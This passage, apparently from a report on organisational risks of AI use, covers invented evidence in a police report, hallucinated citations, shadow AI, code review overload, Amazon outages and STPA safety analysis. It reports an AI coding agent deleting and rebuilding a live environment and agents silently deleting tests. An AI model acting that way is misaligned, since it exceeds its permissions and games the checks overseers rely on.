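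A British case that came to light in January 2026 involved more layers of an organisation. On 16 October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham advised the football club Aston Villa not to sell tickets to supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club, for a match in November. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. After public criticism, the group's chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing so that the group could reconsider its advice. The police report, dated 24 October, described a match between Maccabi and West Ham in November 2023 that never took place.

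In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), traces the match to a search the force made with Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. Some of the contents of the force's report had not gone through its intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match took no part in preparing it. Someone at the most senior level still approved the report, and the force then drew its main messages to the media from it.

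By then, senior officers no longer knew where the claim had come from. The chief constable told MPs on 6 January that the force had not used AI. He later apologised in a letter, quoted by PC Gamer, saying he had understood that the match came from a Google search. He left his job before a parliamentary committee reported in February that Copilot had led to more of the inaccurate evidence (Harris, 2026, *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban*).

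The advisory group had made its decision eight days before the report, so the invented match did not cause the ban. It was also not the most serious error. Cooke lists seven others in the report, most of which exaggerated what Maccabi's fans had done at an earlier match in Amsterdam. The report accused them of throwing members of the public into a river, whereas Dutch police described one Maccabi supporter being thrown into a canal. Cooke concludes that confirmation bias influenced the force's assessment. An officer could have found that the West Ham match never happened by looking at a fixture list, but people are less likely to check a claim that supports what they already think.

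Other organisations have had similar trouble. KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after UBS, the NHS and others said it made untrue claims about them (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* describes fabricated references in several PwC publications. In England and Wales, journalists searching published judgments found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

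This evidence does not show how often such errors occur, because it covers only errors that somebody noticed. In the California and Australian cases, the person who noticed was outside the organisation and knew the field well enough to look up a reference. Internal memos seldom have such readers, so false references may survive longer in them.

### How common unapproved use is

*Shadow AI* is the use of AI tools at work without the organisation's approval or knowledge. Most of the evidence about it is self-reported. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. The survey found that 58% of employees regularly used AI for work, more often through free public tools than employer-provided ones. Some 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they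 used it. The last two figures measure different things, because people may hide permitted use or openly break unenforced rules.

For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 executives and other leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Leaders at 26 of the 27 reported shadow AI, and the remaining organisation had blocked public AI tools early on. Staff mostly used chatbots to draft, summarise and look things up. No one reported unapproved agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software.

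These are also self-reports, from people describing what others do. One interviewee put usage at "close to 80 or 90% of people", which can only be a guess. A few organisations had records of actual behaviour. One company's software for detecting data leaving the company had raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month, and another company's logs showed a large volume of documents going into ChatGPT. Such records are better evidence that staff upload material, but an alert doesn't establish that the material was sensitive or that anyone came to harm. The records also miss whatever employees do on their own phones.

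The absence of agents is the least certain finding. Canale and Soulis say that a company can watch for chatbot use in its web traffic, whereas an agent running on a laptop can look like ordinary software. They cite a vendor's scan of almost 10,000 software developers' working environments, in which half the developers had installed at least one connector that lets an AI model use other tools. Some of these connectors were missing from the employer's central inventory. Developers use far more AI tools than most water company staff, so the scan doesn't contradict the interviews, but it means that a manager who has seen no agents may have been unable to detect them.

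### Why people keep quiet about it

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found little sign of malice among employees who used public AI tools without approval. Employees wanted to save time, and approved tools arrived late or did less than the public ones. One interviewee said that an organisation with five-year planning cycles cannot keep up with the technology. Some managers tolerated the unapproved use, and one expected to block the public tools only after staff had an approved replacement.

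*Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used interviews and surveys to study how freelancers and their clients handle disclosure of AI use. Freelancers most commonly told a client about AI only if the client asked. Nearly two-thirds believed that clients could usually tell from the work itself, but clients were much less sure, rating their confidence at 3.11 out of 5. One freelancer treated a client's failure to mention AI as "a silent 'yes'". A worker can therefore feel honest while saying nothing to a client who doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

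People also fear being judged. Hwang and colleagues cite research in which merely labelling work as AI-assisted changed how credible readers found it. Freelancers depend on their ratings and may have more to lose from such a label than salaried staff, so the results may not apply to an ordinary office. But an employer who wants to know where a document came from would be unwise to rely on employees to volunteer that information.

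Banning AI may not solve the problem. Several of the Australian leaders thought that strict blocking would push staff onto personal devices, where, as one said, "we can't see it at all". Approving AI only for certain tasks can fail too. Deloitte had permission to use it on computer code and then used it on footnotes as well. In both the Deloitte and *Lacey* cases, it might have worked better to require the sender of a document to mark which passages came from AI and which references a person had looked up. The next reader would then at least have known what still needed checking.

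### The labour behind a working assistant

Staff also hide work that makes an AI system better. In late 2025, Lee and colleagues published project member Shang Chieh Lee's account of an attempt to make Microsoft Copilot useful at a university. The project aimed to let non-technical staff ask questions in plain language about spending from a staff development fund. But the transaction log was on course to exceed 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, more than the model could take in at once.

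Lee wrote a program that joined and summarised the raw data before it went to Copilot. A user who got a sensible answer would have no reason to suspect that an ordinary script had done much of the processing. Lee's less technical work was also hard to see. He had to reassure colleagues who feared for their jobs and negotiate with people who wanted control of the project. A bureaucratic obstacle delayed the project for months until a senior academic intervened. Gasser would have called all this articulation work.

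Managers saw little of the technical work but, by Lee's account, did notice that the project was outside their control. One manager suggested tying an earlier project to a centrally run system, and publicly questioned Lee's job title after Lee declined. A senior leader insisted that the new project must cost nothing and go through central approval. Lee eventually took the work to academics in other faculties.

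The script was useful, but it was unofficial and Lee had developed it in private. If Lee had left, the university might have discovered that its assistant depended on a program nobody else understood. A director who looked only at Copilot's answers would have overestimated what the product could do, and might have bought it for other departments that had nobody to write such a script.

The account covers one project and relies on the field notes, emails and memories of one person, who was a party to the dispute. Lee notes that the managers' motives are a matter of perception, but the account doesn't include their side. The manager who wanted a centrally run system may have been trying to prevent the kind of private dependency that followed. The study is good evidence that labour can be hidden in this way, but it didn't measure how many hours that labour took or how accurate the assistant's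 answers were.

### Time saved by one person and lost by another

In September 2025 researchers from BetterUp Labs, part of a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab described another hidden problem in the *Harvard Business Review*. They called it *workslop*, meaning AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. About 40% of the 1,150 full-time US office workers they surveyed said they had received such work in the previous month. They reported spending just under two hours, on average, dealing with each instance.

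The researchers used these times and the respondents' salaries to calculate a cost of $186 a month for each person affected. For a company of 10,000 people, with about 41% affected, that is 4,100 × $186 × 12, or a little over $9 million a year.

This estimate relies on people's recollections. The respondents had to judge whether AI had written what they received, and may have blamed it for bad work that a colleague had done without it. The calculation doesn't subtract the time that people already spent on bad memos before 2022. It also leaves out the time that senders saved. If a sender saves three hours and the recipient loses two, the company still gains an hour.

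The idea behind the $9 million estimate is sound, even if the figure is not. An employer who measures AI's benefit by how fast each person finishes a draft will count the time the sender saves but not the time the recipient loses. The coal mines that paid cuttermen by the yard made the same mistake. But workslop is poor work by definition, so measuring the quality of each sender's work would catch much of it.

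An experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble points the other way. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues described it in a 2025 working paper, *The Cybernetic Teammate*. They had 776 employees develop ideas for real product problems, and randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a GPT-4-based assistant. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert judges then rated the proposals, without knowing how they had been produced. Compared with people working alone without AI, the results were:

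| | Improvement in quality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | 0.24 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 |

When working alone without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With the assistant, both groups produced balanced proposals. The AI seems to have supplied some of the knowledge that a colleague in another department would normally provide. If that happens in daily work, assistants could reduce the misunderstandings between departments that caused trouble in many of the older cases.

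However, the experiment lasted only a day for each participant and ended when the judges received the proposals, so it did not test what happens when someone else has to build on them. Over a longer period, the assistant might also reduce contact between departments. An employee who can get a passable commercial opinion from it has less reason to call the commercial department, and such calls are also how each department finds out what the other is doing.

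Direct measurements of harm to whole organisations are scarce. The amounts of the court's sanction and Deloitte's refund are known exactly, but they are small for large firms. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 IBM study of organisations that had suffered data breaches. One in five reported a breach due to shadow AI, and organisations with a lot of shadow AI paid on average $670,000 more per breach. Firms that cannot control their staff's AI use may also have weak security in other ways, so shadow AI may not account for the whole difference.

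The Australian infrastructure study found no major incidents. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues worry about what they call assurance erosion, in which an organisation gradually loses the ability to show how its documents and decisions came about. Their concern is a reasonable inference from the interviews, but the study did not measure assurance erosion.

A firm could cheaply measure part of this problem by putting a few known false references into internal drafts and counting how many survive each handover. It would warn staff in general terms beforehand and remove the remaining references afterwards.

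## AI-written software and the limits of human review

The offices in those cases seldom recorded who had checked what, but software teams usually do, because a colleague has to approve most changes before anyone else relies on them. A programmer works on a separate branch of a product's code and, when a change is ready, opens a *pull request*, a proposal to add it to the shared version. In *code review*, one or more colleagues read the changed lines, comment, and either approve the change or ask for revisions. Someone then merges the approved change into the shared code, and *deployment* puts the new version on the computers that serve customers.

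Reviewers look for defects, but review also spreads knowledge of the code and makes more than one person responsible for it, as Newman, Bird and colleagues explain in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). AI coding agents can write a change in minutes, but a person still needs time to read it. A team's *review capacity* is the amount of work its people can check properly in a given time. If programmers write faster and review capacity stays the same, the team has the same problem as the claims office with large payments.

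### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

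Early users of AI were far more productive than other developers before they adopted it, so the researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after first using AI, rather than comparing users with non-users. They estimated what would have happened anyway from colleagues whose AI use did not change in those months. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a rise of 30%, while such colleagues go from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%, the estimated effect of AI is an increase of about 18% (1.30/1.10 ≈ 1.18).

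By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Output hardly changed when the email went out. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and was higher still among those who went on to use it heavily. He et al.'s main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the doubling happened across all developers at the same time, so the researchers cannot tell how much of it was due to AI. The size of the effect is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

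Developers were producing more code, not just meeting the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues could not measure how much of the code was useful.

Somebody had to review all this. The number of developers acting as reviewers grew to 1.5 times its earlier level while the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. Review changed as a result:

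| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while that person's approvals without a comment roughly doubled. If every reviewer had kept commenting at the old rate, the share of pull requests with a comment would have fallen from 39% to about 19% (39 × 1.5/3.1), and it actually fell to 21%. The amount of careful human review therefore seems to have stayed close to fixed while the number of changes tripled, although an approval without a comment may also follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

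### What the flat revert rate can show

Developers often undo a bad merged change with another change, called a revert. The share of pull requests that were reverts had fallen slightly by the end of the study. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging a change the company had labelled as AI-authored. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

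The number of AI-written changes that engineers had to undo is fairly good evidence that the changes were not full of obvious faults, since otherwise the number would have been much higher. Review before the shift was also less thorough than the 89% figure suggests, because half of all pull requests were approved without comment. The AI reviewers may have caught much of what people used to catch.

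It is much weaker evidence that the company could safely do without the lost reviews. If the share of reverts had stayed exactly the same, the company would still have had about three times as many bad changes to undo, because the total number of changes had grown. Customers notice the number of breakdowns, not the share of changes that cause them. At the usage levels of April 2026, the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests of all kinds. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old faults or fixing new ones that the AI had introduced. He and colleagues lacked the records to tell which.

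Reverts also depend on somebody noticing a fault. A broken payment page gets attention within minutes. A security hole may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, and code that is needlessly hard to change causes no trouble until someone needs to change it. The share of AI-authored pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025 and the records end in April 2026, which means much of this code was less than six months old when the records ended. People who would otherwise have learned how the code worked by reviewing it may not be able to help when it fails. In Newman and colleagues' survey of another company, half of the respondents said that code review had become less useful for learning new ways to write code, while 28% disagreed.

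Each developer and AI tool did well by the company's own measure, and review thinned because of their combined output. The thinning is therefore an emergent property of the company. It does not count as an organisational failure, because He and colleagues found no serious harm. But they did not have records of outages or security incidents, where serious harm would appear first.

### How a review queue grows

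A simple model from queueing theory shows why a modest rise in output can overwhelm a team that was coping easily. Suppose a team reviews one change at a time, in order of arrival, and can complete μ reviews a day. On average, λ changes arrive each day and each spends W days waiting for and undergoing review.

A new change finds, on average, L others ahead of it. Each takes 1/μ days to review, and then its own review takes another 1/μ, so W = (L + 1)/μ. Since λ changes arrive each day and each stays for W days, L is also equal to λW. Substituting this into the first equation gives

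W = 1/(μ − λ)

For a team that can review 10 changes a day:

| Changes arriving per day | Average days per change | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.18 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 99 |

When arrivals double from 4.5 to 9 a day, the average time rises more than fivefold, although the team can still review everything it receives. If 10 or more arrive each day, the queue never stabilises. The delay grows so fast near the limit because reviewers cannot save idle hours for busier periods.

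The model assumes that changes arrive at random at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution, that the team works like a single reviewer, and that nobody withdraws a change or hurries because the queue is long. In practice, programmers often submit work in bursts, which makes waits longer, and teams have several reviewers working in parallel. The numbers are therefore illustrative and would not predict the delay at any particular firm.

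The assumption that nobody hurries is the least realistic. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the slowest tenth of merged changes took more than about 66 hours from first draft to merging at the worst point in 2025, though this threshold later fell. But among changes that received a written human comment, the same threshold rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak of about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. The company had shortened its overall delays by letting more changes bypass the careful reviewers, some of them through AI review and automatic approval.

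The model shows how turnaround time can mislead a manager into thinking that review is working better than ever. Suppose 9 changes arrive each day and each takes an average of one day to get through review, including waiting. If the team lets half of them skip human review, the average for the rest falls to 0.18 days. If the reviewers instead skim, and get through 20 changes a day, the average falls to 1/(20 − 9), or 0.09 days, half what it was before output doubled.

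### More code than releases

One company cannot represent an industry, and this one was unusually keen on AI. DORA, a research programme at Google, has surveyed people in many organisations, though it relies on their accounts of their own work. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) separates two aspects of software delivery. *Throughput* covers how often a team deploys, how long a change takes to reach customers, and how fast the team recovers from a failed deployment. *Instability* covers the share of deployments that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident.

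People who used AI more reported being more effective individually in both 2024 and 2025, but the results for delivery changed:

| Compared with similar people who used AI less | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Lower | Higher |
| Instability | Higher | Higher |

In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% less throughput and 7.2% more instability. In its summer 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, adoption was associated with more throughput, but still with more instability. DORA suggests that teams had adapted to the speed but the systems around them had not yet.

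That explanation is plausible, but the surveys cannot test it. Each covers a single point in time, so it cannot rule out that pressure to ship leads a firm both to push AI on its staff and to break things more often. A firm's size or habits may also matter more than its tools. The 2025 measure of AI adoption combined how much people relied on AI, how much they trusted it and how readily they turned to it. RedMonk (2025) warns that the report changed both its name and its scope that year, which is a reason to compare the direction of results across years rather than their size.

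DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget he was not surprised that throughput improved before instability came down. If he is right, instability should have fallen since, but the same survey will not show whether it has. *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports DORA's announcement that it would not run one in 2026. An interview in *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026) describes this as Google's decision to stop the annual survey altogether. In the last survey, 61% of respondents had never used an AI agent that works unsupervised, so the series offers little evidence about the agents of 2026.

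Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed records of what developers did instead of asking them. They had data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, since by 2026 a developer with no recorded AI use might well be using it privately. These are the estimated levels after a developer had adopted all three generations of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own:

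| | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to weak links. Each stage of production needs both the output of the previous stage and some human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. They put the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, where zero would mean that they are useful only in fixed proportions.

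A simplified single stage shows what 0.25 implies. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort spent on checking and releasing it, both starting at 1 and given equal weight. Output is then

Y = (0.5X⁻³ + 0.5H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by about 21%, and no amount of additional code raises it by more than 26%. Increasing both code and human effort by 10% raises output by 10%. So once code is plentiful, an employer gains little from a faster coding tool and much more from additional people to check and release the code, or from tools that can do that work.

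The data fit this account but don't prove that code review is the weak link. The largest fall in the table, from lines of code to commits, comes before colleagues review anything. The later fall, from 2.5 for pull requests to 1.3 for releases, spans review, but also testing, deciding what to offer customers, and waiting for the right moment to launch. Releases can also contain more than they used to, in which case counting them understates the gain. Demirer and colleagues partly address this with data from four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose but their total use in the first three months did not. Those apps may be poor, or customers may be slow to find them. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use.

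Companies that sell tools to developers publish similar findings, which deserve less weight because the sellers choose what to measure and often sell a product meant to fix the problem. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by the toolmaker JetBrains. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites telemetry from more than 10,000 developers in which merged pull requests rose by 98% and review time by 91%, while the organisations' delivery did not improve. The pattern agrees with the two independent studies, but the evidence is second-hand and adds little to them.

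### Amazon's outages

Outages at Amazon in the winter of 2025–26 became the best-known examples of AI-assisted changes going wrong, but Amazon disputes most of the press's interpretation of them.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a service Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending had failed for 13 hours the previous December. The newspaper's sources said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, make changes to the system, and the agent had chosen to delete and rebuild the environment. Amazon attributed the failure to human error, saying that an engineer had broader access rights than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It added that the failure had affected one service in one region.

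The two accounts disagree more about blame than about what happened. An agent can delete a live system only if someone has given it the power to, but a person with the same power would probably have hesitated. On either account, narrower permissions or a second person's approval would have prevented the deletion. The harm came from one human-AI pair having too much access, rather than from how sound pieces of work combined.

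On 5 March 2026 Amazon's shopping site failed for several hours. Within days the Financial Times reported that an internal briefing note listed changes made with the help of generative AI among the factors behind a recent run of incidents. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved code written by AI, and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

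Amazon's account of that incident gives the main steps but little detail. A system changed, and nobody updated the wiki page that described it. The outdated page did no harm until an engineer asked an AI tool for help and the tool based its answer on it. The engineer acted on that answer in a live system, and Amazon's safeguards did not limit the effects of the mistake.

Anyone who opened the wiki page might have seen when it was last edited, or remembered that the team had since changed its methods. An answer in a chat window may not include the date or prompt that memory. The engineer could perhaps have asked for the source and checked it, so it is hard to call this human-AI pair sound. But even a more careful engineer would have left the page uncorrected for the next person who asked. The people who should have kept the wiki current had no reason to think that an AI could now pass on the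 contents of a neglected page to an engineer who had never opened it.

The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied having introduced such a rule. If Amazon's description of the wiki incident is right, the reported rule might not have prevented it. An engineer who asks an AI tool a question and then makes the change by hand may not think of it as AI-assisted, and a senior engineer who reviews the change will see it as a colleague's work. A company that tracks only AI-written code will miss incidents of this kind.

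Neither side says that overloaded reviewers let these changes through, so the outages are not evidence of a problem with the review queue. They are better evidence about permissions and documents.

### Remedies for overloaded review

Companies have responded in several ways, and few of the responses add any review capacity.

Engineers are traditionally advised to keep changes small, because a reviewer can follow 30 lines more easily than 300, and an engineer can undo a small change without losing much else. At the company He and colleagues studied, changes got longer instead. Each reviewer had twice as many pull requests, and the typical one was about 1.7 times as long, which suggests roughly 3.5 times as many lines to read. But splitting a large change into ten small ones does not reduce the total number of lines. It can also hide a fault in how the ten fit together, since ten different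 reviewers may each see a harmless piece.

*Staged release* limits the damage when review misses a fault. The company gives a new version to, for example, 1% of its customers and watches for an hour before continuing or rolling back. A fault that breaks every order then affects 1% of customers for an hour. This works well for faults that appear quickly, but does little about a security hole or slowly accumulating errors in a database. It also limits how many changes can go out, since if each needs an hour alone, only 24 fit in a day. A company with 100 must bundle or overlap them, and when errors rise, staff must first work out which change is responsible. Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and capacity to roll back bad changes after its monthly merged changes more than doubled, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

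Automated tests are the easiest check to expand, because a computer can run them on every change. They catch only what somebody thought to test. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding of the task can affect both, and the tests will pass. In the foreword to the 2025 DORA report, Gene Kim, who helped found the research, mentions agents that silently deleted tests. A team can guard against both problems by having a person write or approve the tests for the most important behaviour and by preventing agents from changing them.

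AI review adds capacity, and reviewers like it. But Newman and colleagues, who interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company in the summer of 2026, found that those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. Developers with the heaviest loads may be the most likely to use AI review, which would hide a real benefit, and only 9% of those invited took part. Still, the result counts against the hope that a company can solve the problem just by buying an AI reviewer. An AI reviewer may also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code if the two are similar.

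AI review may be most useful in changing what human reviewers look for. In the same survey, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 56% said they now spent more effort checking whether a change addressed the right problem. An AI reviewer can point out a loop that never ends, but it is less likely to detect that the customer asked for something else. Human reviewers could use the time this saves to check that changes meet the customer's request, provided that the growing number of changes does not use it up.

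The most direct response is to require that a person approve everything. Open-source projects, to which anyone may submit code, often do this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, in which 118 had a policy on AI. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement. At the other extreme, the software firm StrongDM instructed its agents that humans must not review code (quoted by Newman and colleagues).

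A rule of this kind guarantees that someone approves the code, but not that anyone reads it. If a proper review takes half an hour, a reviewer with two hours a day can review four changes. If the rule sends eight, the reviewer must either leave four in a queue or hurry through them all. Figures from He and colleagues suggest that people choose to hurry. Requiring a senior engineer's approval makes the shortage of review time worse, because there are fewer senior engineers and everyone else usually asks them for help already. It also lets the author be less careful, as the lawyers in the *Lacey* case were when each expected another to check the citations. The rule makes sense for a few dangerous changes, such as deleting a live database, where the company can accept the delay.

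The remaining option is to ask more of the author. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and found that few would reject a change merely because AI had written it. They wanted a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence of testing beyond the routine automatic checks, and a named person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. Without these, the reviewer has to do the author's work. Developers in Newman and colleagues' study likewise rated moving work back to authors and their tools among the most helpful strategies, along with better organisational support for review. One form of support they mentioned was writing down unwritten knowledge so that AI tools could use it. Amazon's experience suggests that a company that does this should also decide who will keep those documents up to date.

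These demands slow the author down, which a company with a target for merged pull requests may not welcome. But they also reduce the number of changes that reach the queue. In the model, reducing arrivals from 9 a day to 8, with no additional reviewers, cuts the average time from a day to half a day. He and colleagues recommend that a company set targets for how much human review its code gets as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes may go through without any. At the company they studied, much of this had depended on how busy the reviewers were, and the target for merged pull requests gave managers no sign of it.

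## Ways to assess a whole organisation

Researchers had to search more than two years of the software company's records to see how its reviewing had changed. A company can also look for such weaknesses in advance by working out who gives instructions to whom and what each of them learns about the results. Safety engineers have developed methods for this, mostly for aircraft, cars and weapons, and a few people have begun to apply similar methods to AI.

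### Safety as a problem of control

At a chemical works in England, a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water into a condenser. Its programmers had instructions to make it leave every setting unchanged and sound an alarm if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, and the computer followed its program. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through a relief valve into the air.

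Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer, describes this accident in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). No component had failed, and the sensor, the program and the valve would each have passed a check against its specification, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident. The instruction to hold everything still is a reasonable response to most alarms, and it became dangerous only when it coincided with a reaction that needed more cooling.

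Leveson separates reliability from safety. A valve is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and an engineer can test that on a bench. Whether it is safe depends on the plant around it. In these terms, the monthly scores in the claims office measure how reliable each pair is.

Her model, called STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. A hazardous process has limits, such as a maximum pressure, and a *controller* has to keep it within them. The controller, which may be a program, an operator or a manager, gives instructions, receives feedback, and chooses the next instruction according to its picture of the process. Accidents often happen because that picture is wrong. In his training slides, John Thomas (2024), who developed the method's practical side with Leveson, gives the example of a spacecraft coming in to land. Vibration from its unfolding legs registers as a touchdown,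 so the computer switches off the thrusters in mid-air.

An organisation's *control structure* is the set of instructions and feedback, from the machinery up to managers and regulators, that keeps its processes within safe limits. Rasmussen had described work drifting towards those limits. Leveson's model also covers who is supposed to prevent this drift and what they would need to know.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) uses as its main example a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Staff were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which had not reacted with the catalyst in earlier tests. The catalyst's composition had changed since then, but nobody had repeated the tests. The two reacted and gave off gas. An automatic system closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as designed, but this also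 trapped the gas. The operators could not see how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was starting too slowly and added heat.

The operators had not been trained to start the plant and were following incomplete instructions, so their work was not sound. But even a very careful operator would probably have believed, as the designers did, that a runaway reaction was impossible. The changed catalyst had already caused incidents at other Shell sites, but that knowledge either had not reached Moerdijk or had not been applied there. An office that tests an AI model once and then accepts every update from the supplier is similarly relying on an old test.

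### STPA in the claims office

STAMP is a way to explain accidents, and *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is the procedure for using it to look for possible accidents before they happen. Leveson and Thomas (2018) wrote the *STPA Handbook* for people applying STPA to real systems. The procedure has four steps, which the hypothetical insurer could follow without special software.

The senior reviewers and the monthly quality sample work as before. In this version of the office, managers also set each handler a target of 15 claims a day, and an IT team installs new versions of the model that all forty assistants use.

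**Naming the losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome the people involved want to avoid, such as customers not getting money they are owed or the insurer paying claims it does not owe. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss. One hazard here is that the office gives the same wrong decision to many customers before anyone can stop it. Another is that it pays large claims nobody has properly checked.

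**Draw the control structure.** The analyst sets down who controls what, and what each controller finds out:

| Who | What they control | What they find out |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | The daily target | Claims decided per day, and each handler's monthly score |
| IT team | The version of the model on every desk | The supplier's test results, and reports of crashes |
| Handlers with assistants | Payments and refusals | The claim file, and their own monthly score |
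| Senior reviewers | Approval of large claims | The large claims in their queue |
| Quality team | Corrections to individual handlers | A monthly sample of each handler's files |

The table is most useful for showing where feedback is missing. Nobody tells the IT team which decisions changed after an update. The managers who set the target do not see the reviewers' queue. When a customer wins an appeal, they get the money, but the quality team does not hear about it.

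**Find the unsafe control actions.** An instruction can be unsafe in four ways, which Thomas (2013) lists in an earlier set of slides. The controller may fail to give an instruction that safety requires, give one that is unsafe, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Two of the office's controls could go wrong like this:

| | Managers' speed target | IT team's model update |
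|---|---|---|
| Missing | They do not lower the target when the reviewers' queue is full | It does not withdraw an update that is causing wrong refusals |
| Wrong | They set a target that leaves no time to open the policy | It puts an update that misreads a clause on all forty desks |
| Mistimed | They raise the target in the week of an update | It installs the update just after the month's audit |
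| Wrong duration | They keep an emergency target after a storm's claims have cleared | It ends a trial before any of the rarer policies have come up |

**Explaining how each failure could arise.** Suppose an update makes the assistant misread the old household clause, which the previous version read correctly. The IT team installs the update on every desk, believing it only makes the assistant faster. The supplier's tests support this belief because they report average accuracy, and errors on a clause found in one file in a hundred hardly change the average. Each handler sees the clause about three times a month and has a target to meet.

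The office decides 12,000 claims a month. About 120 of them involve the clause, and the office wrongly refuses all 120. The quality team sorts its results by handler, so it sees an error rate of about 1%, which is within the limit. If it sorted the same files by clause, it would see an error rate of 100% for this clause.

A test of one human-AI pair could expose the misreading if the tester happened to include the right policy. It could not show that the office can change every desk in a morning but needs a month or more to notice a mistake. That hazard comes from how the office arranges its updates and feedback, and it exists even when the current model makes no mistakes.

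STPA turns a hazard into a constraint that somebody has to enforce. Here it might be that the office must detect and reverse any change in how it treats a type of policy before more than ten customers are affected. The number affected is

claims per day × share with the clause × share of desks updated × days until reversal

With all forty desks updated, this is 600 × 0.01 × 1, or six customers a day, and the office breaks the limit on the second day. If it starts with four desks, the rate falls to 0.6 a day and the office has about 16 working days before it breaks the limit. A monthly audit would still be too slow, because 20 days at 0.6 a day is 12 customers. So starting small, as software companies do with staged releases, is not enough without faster feedback.

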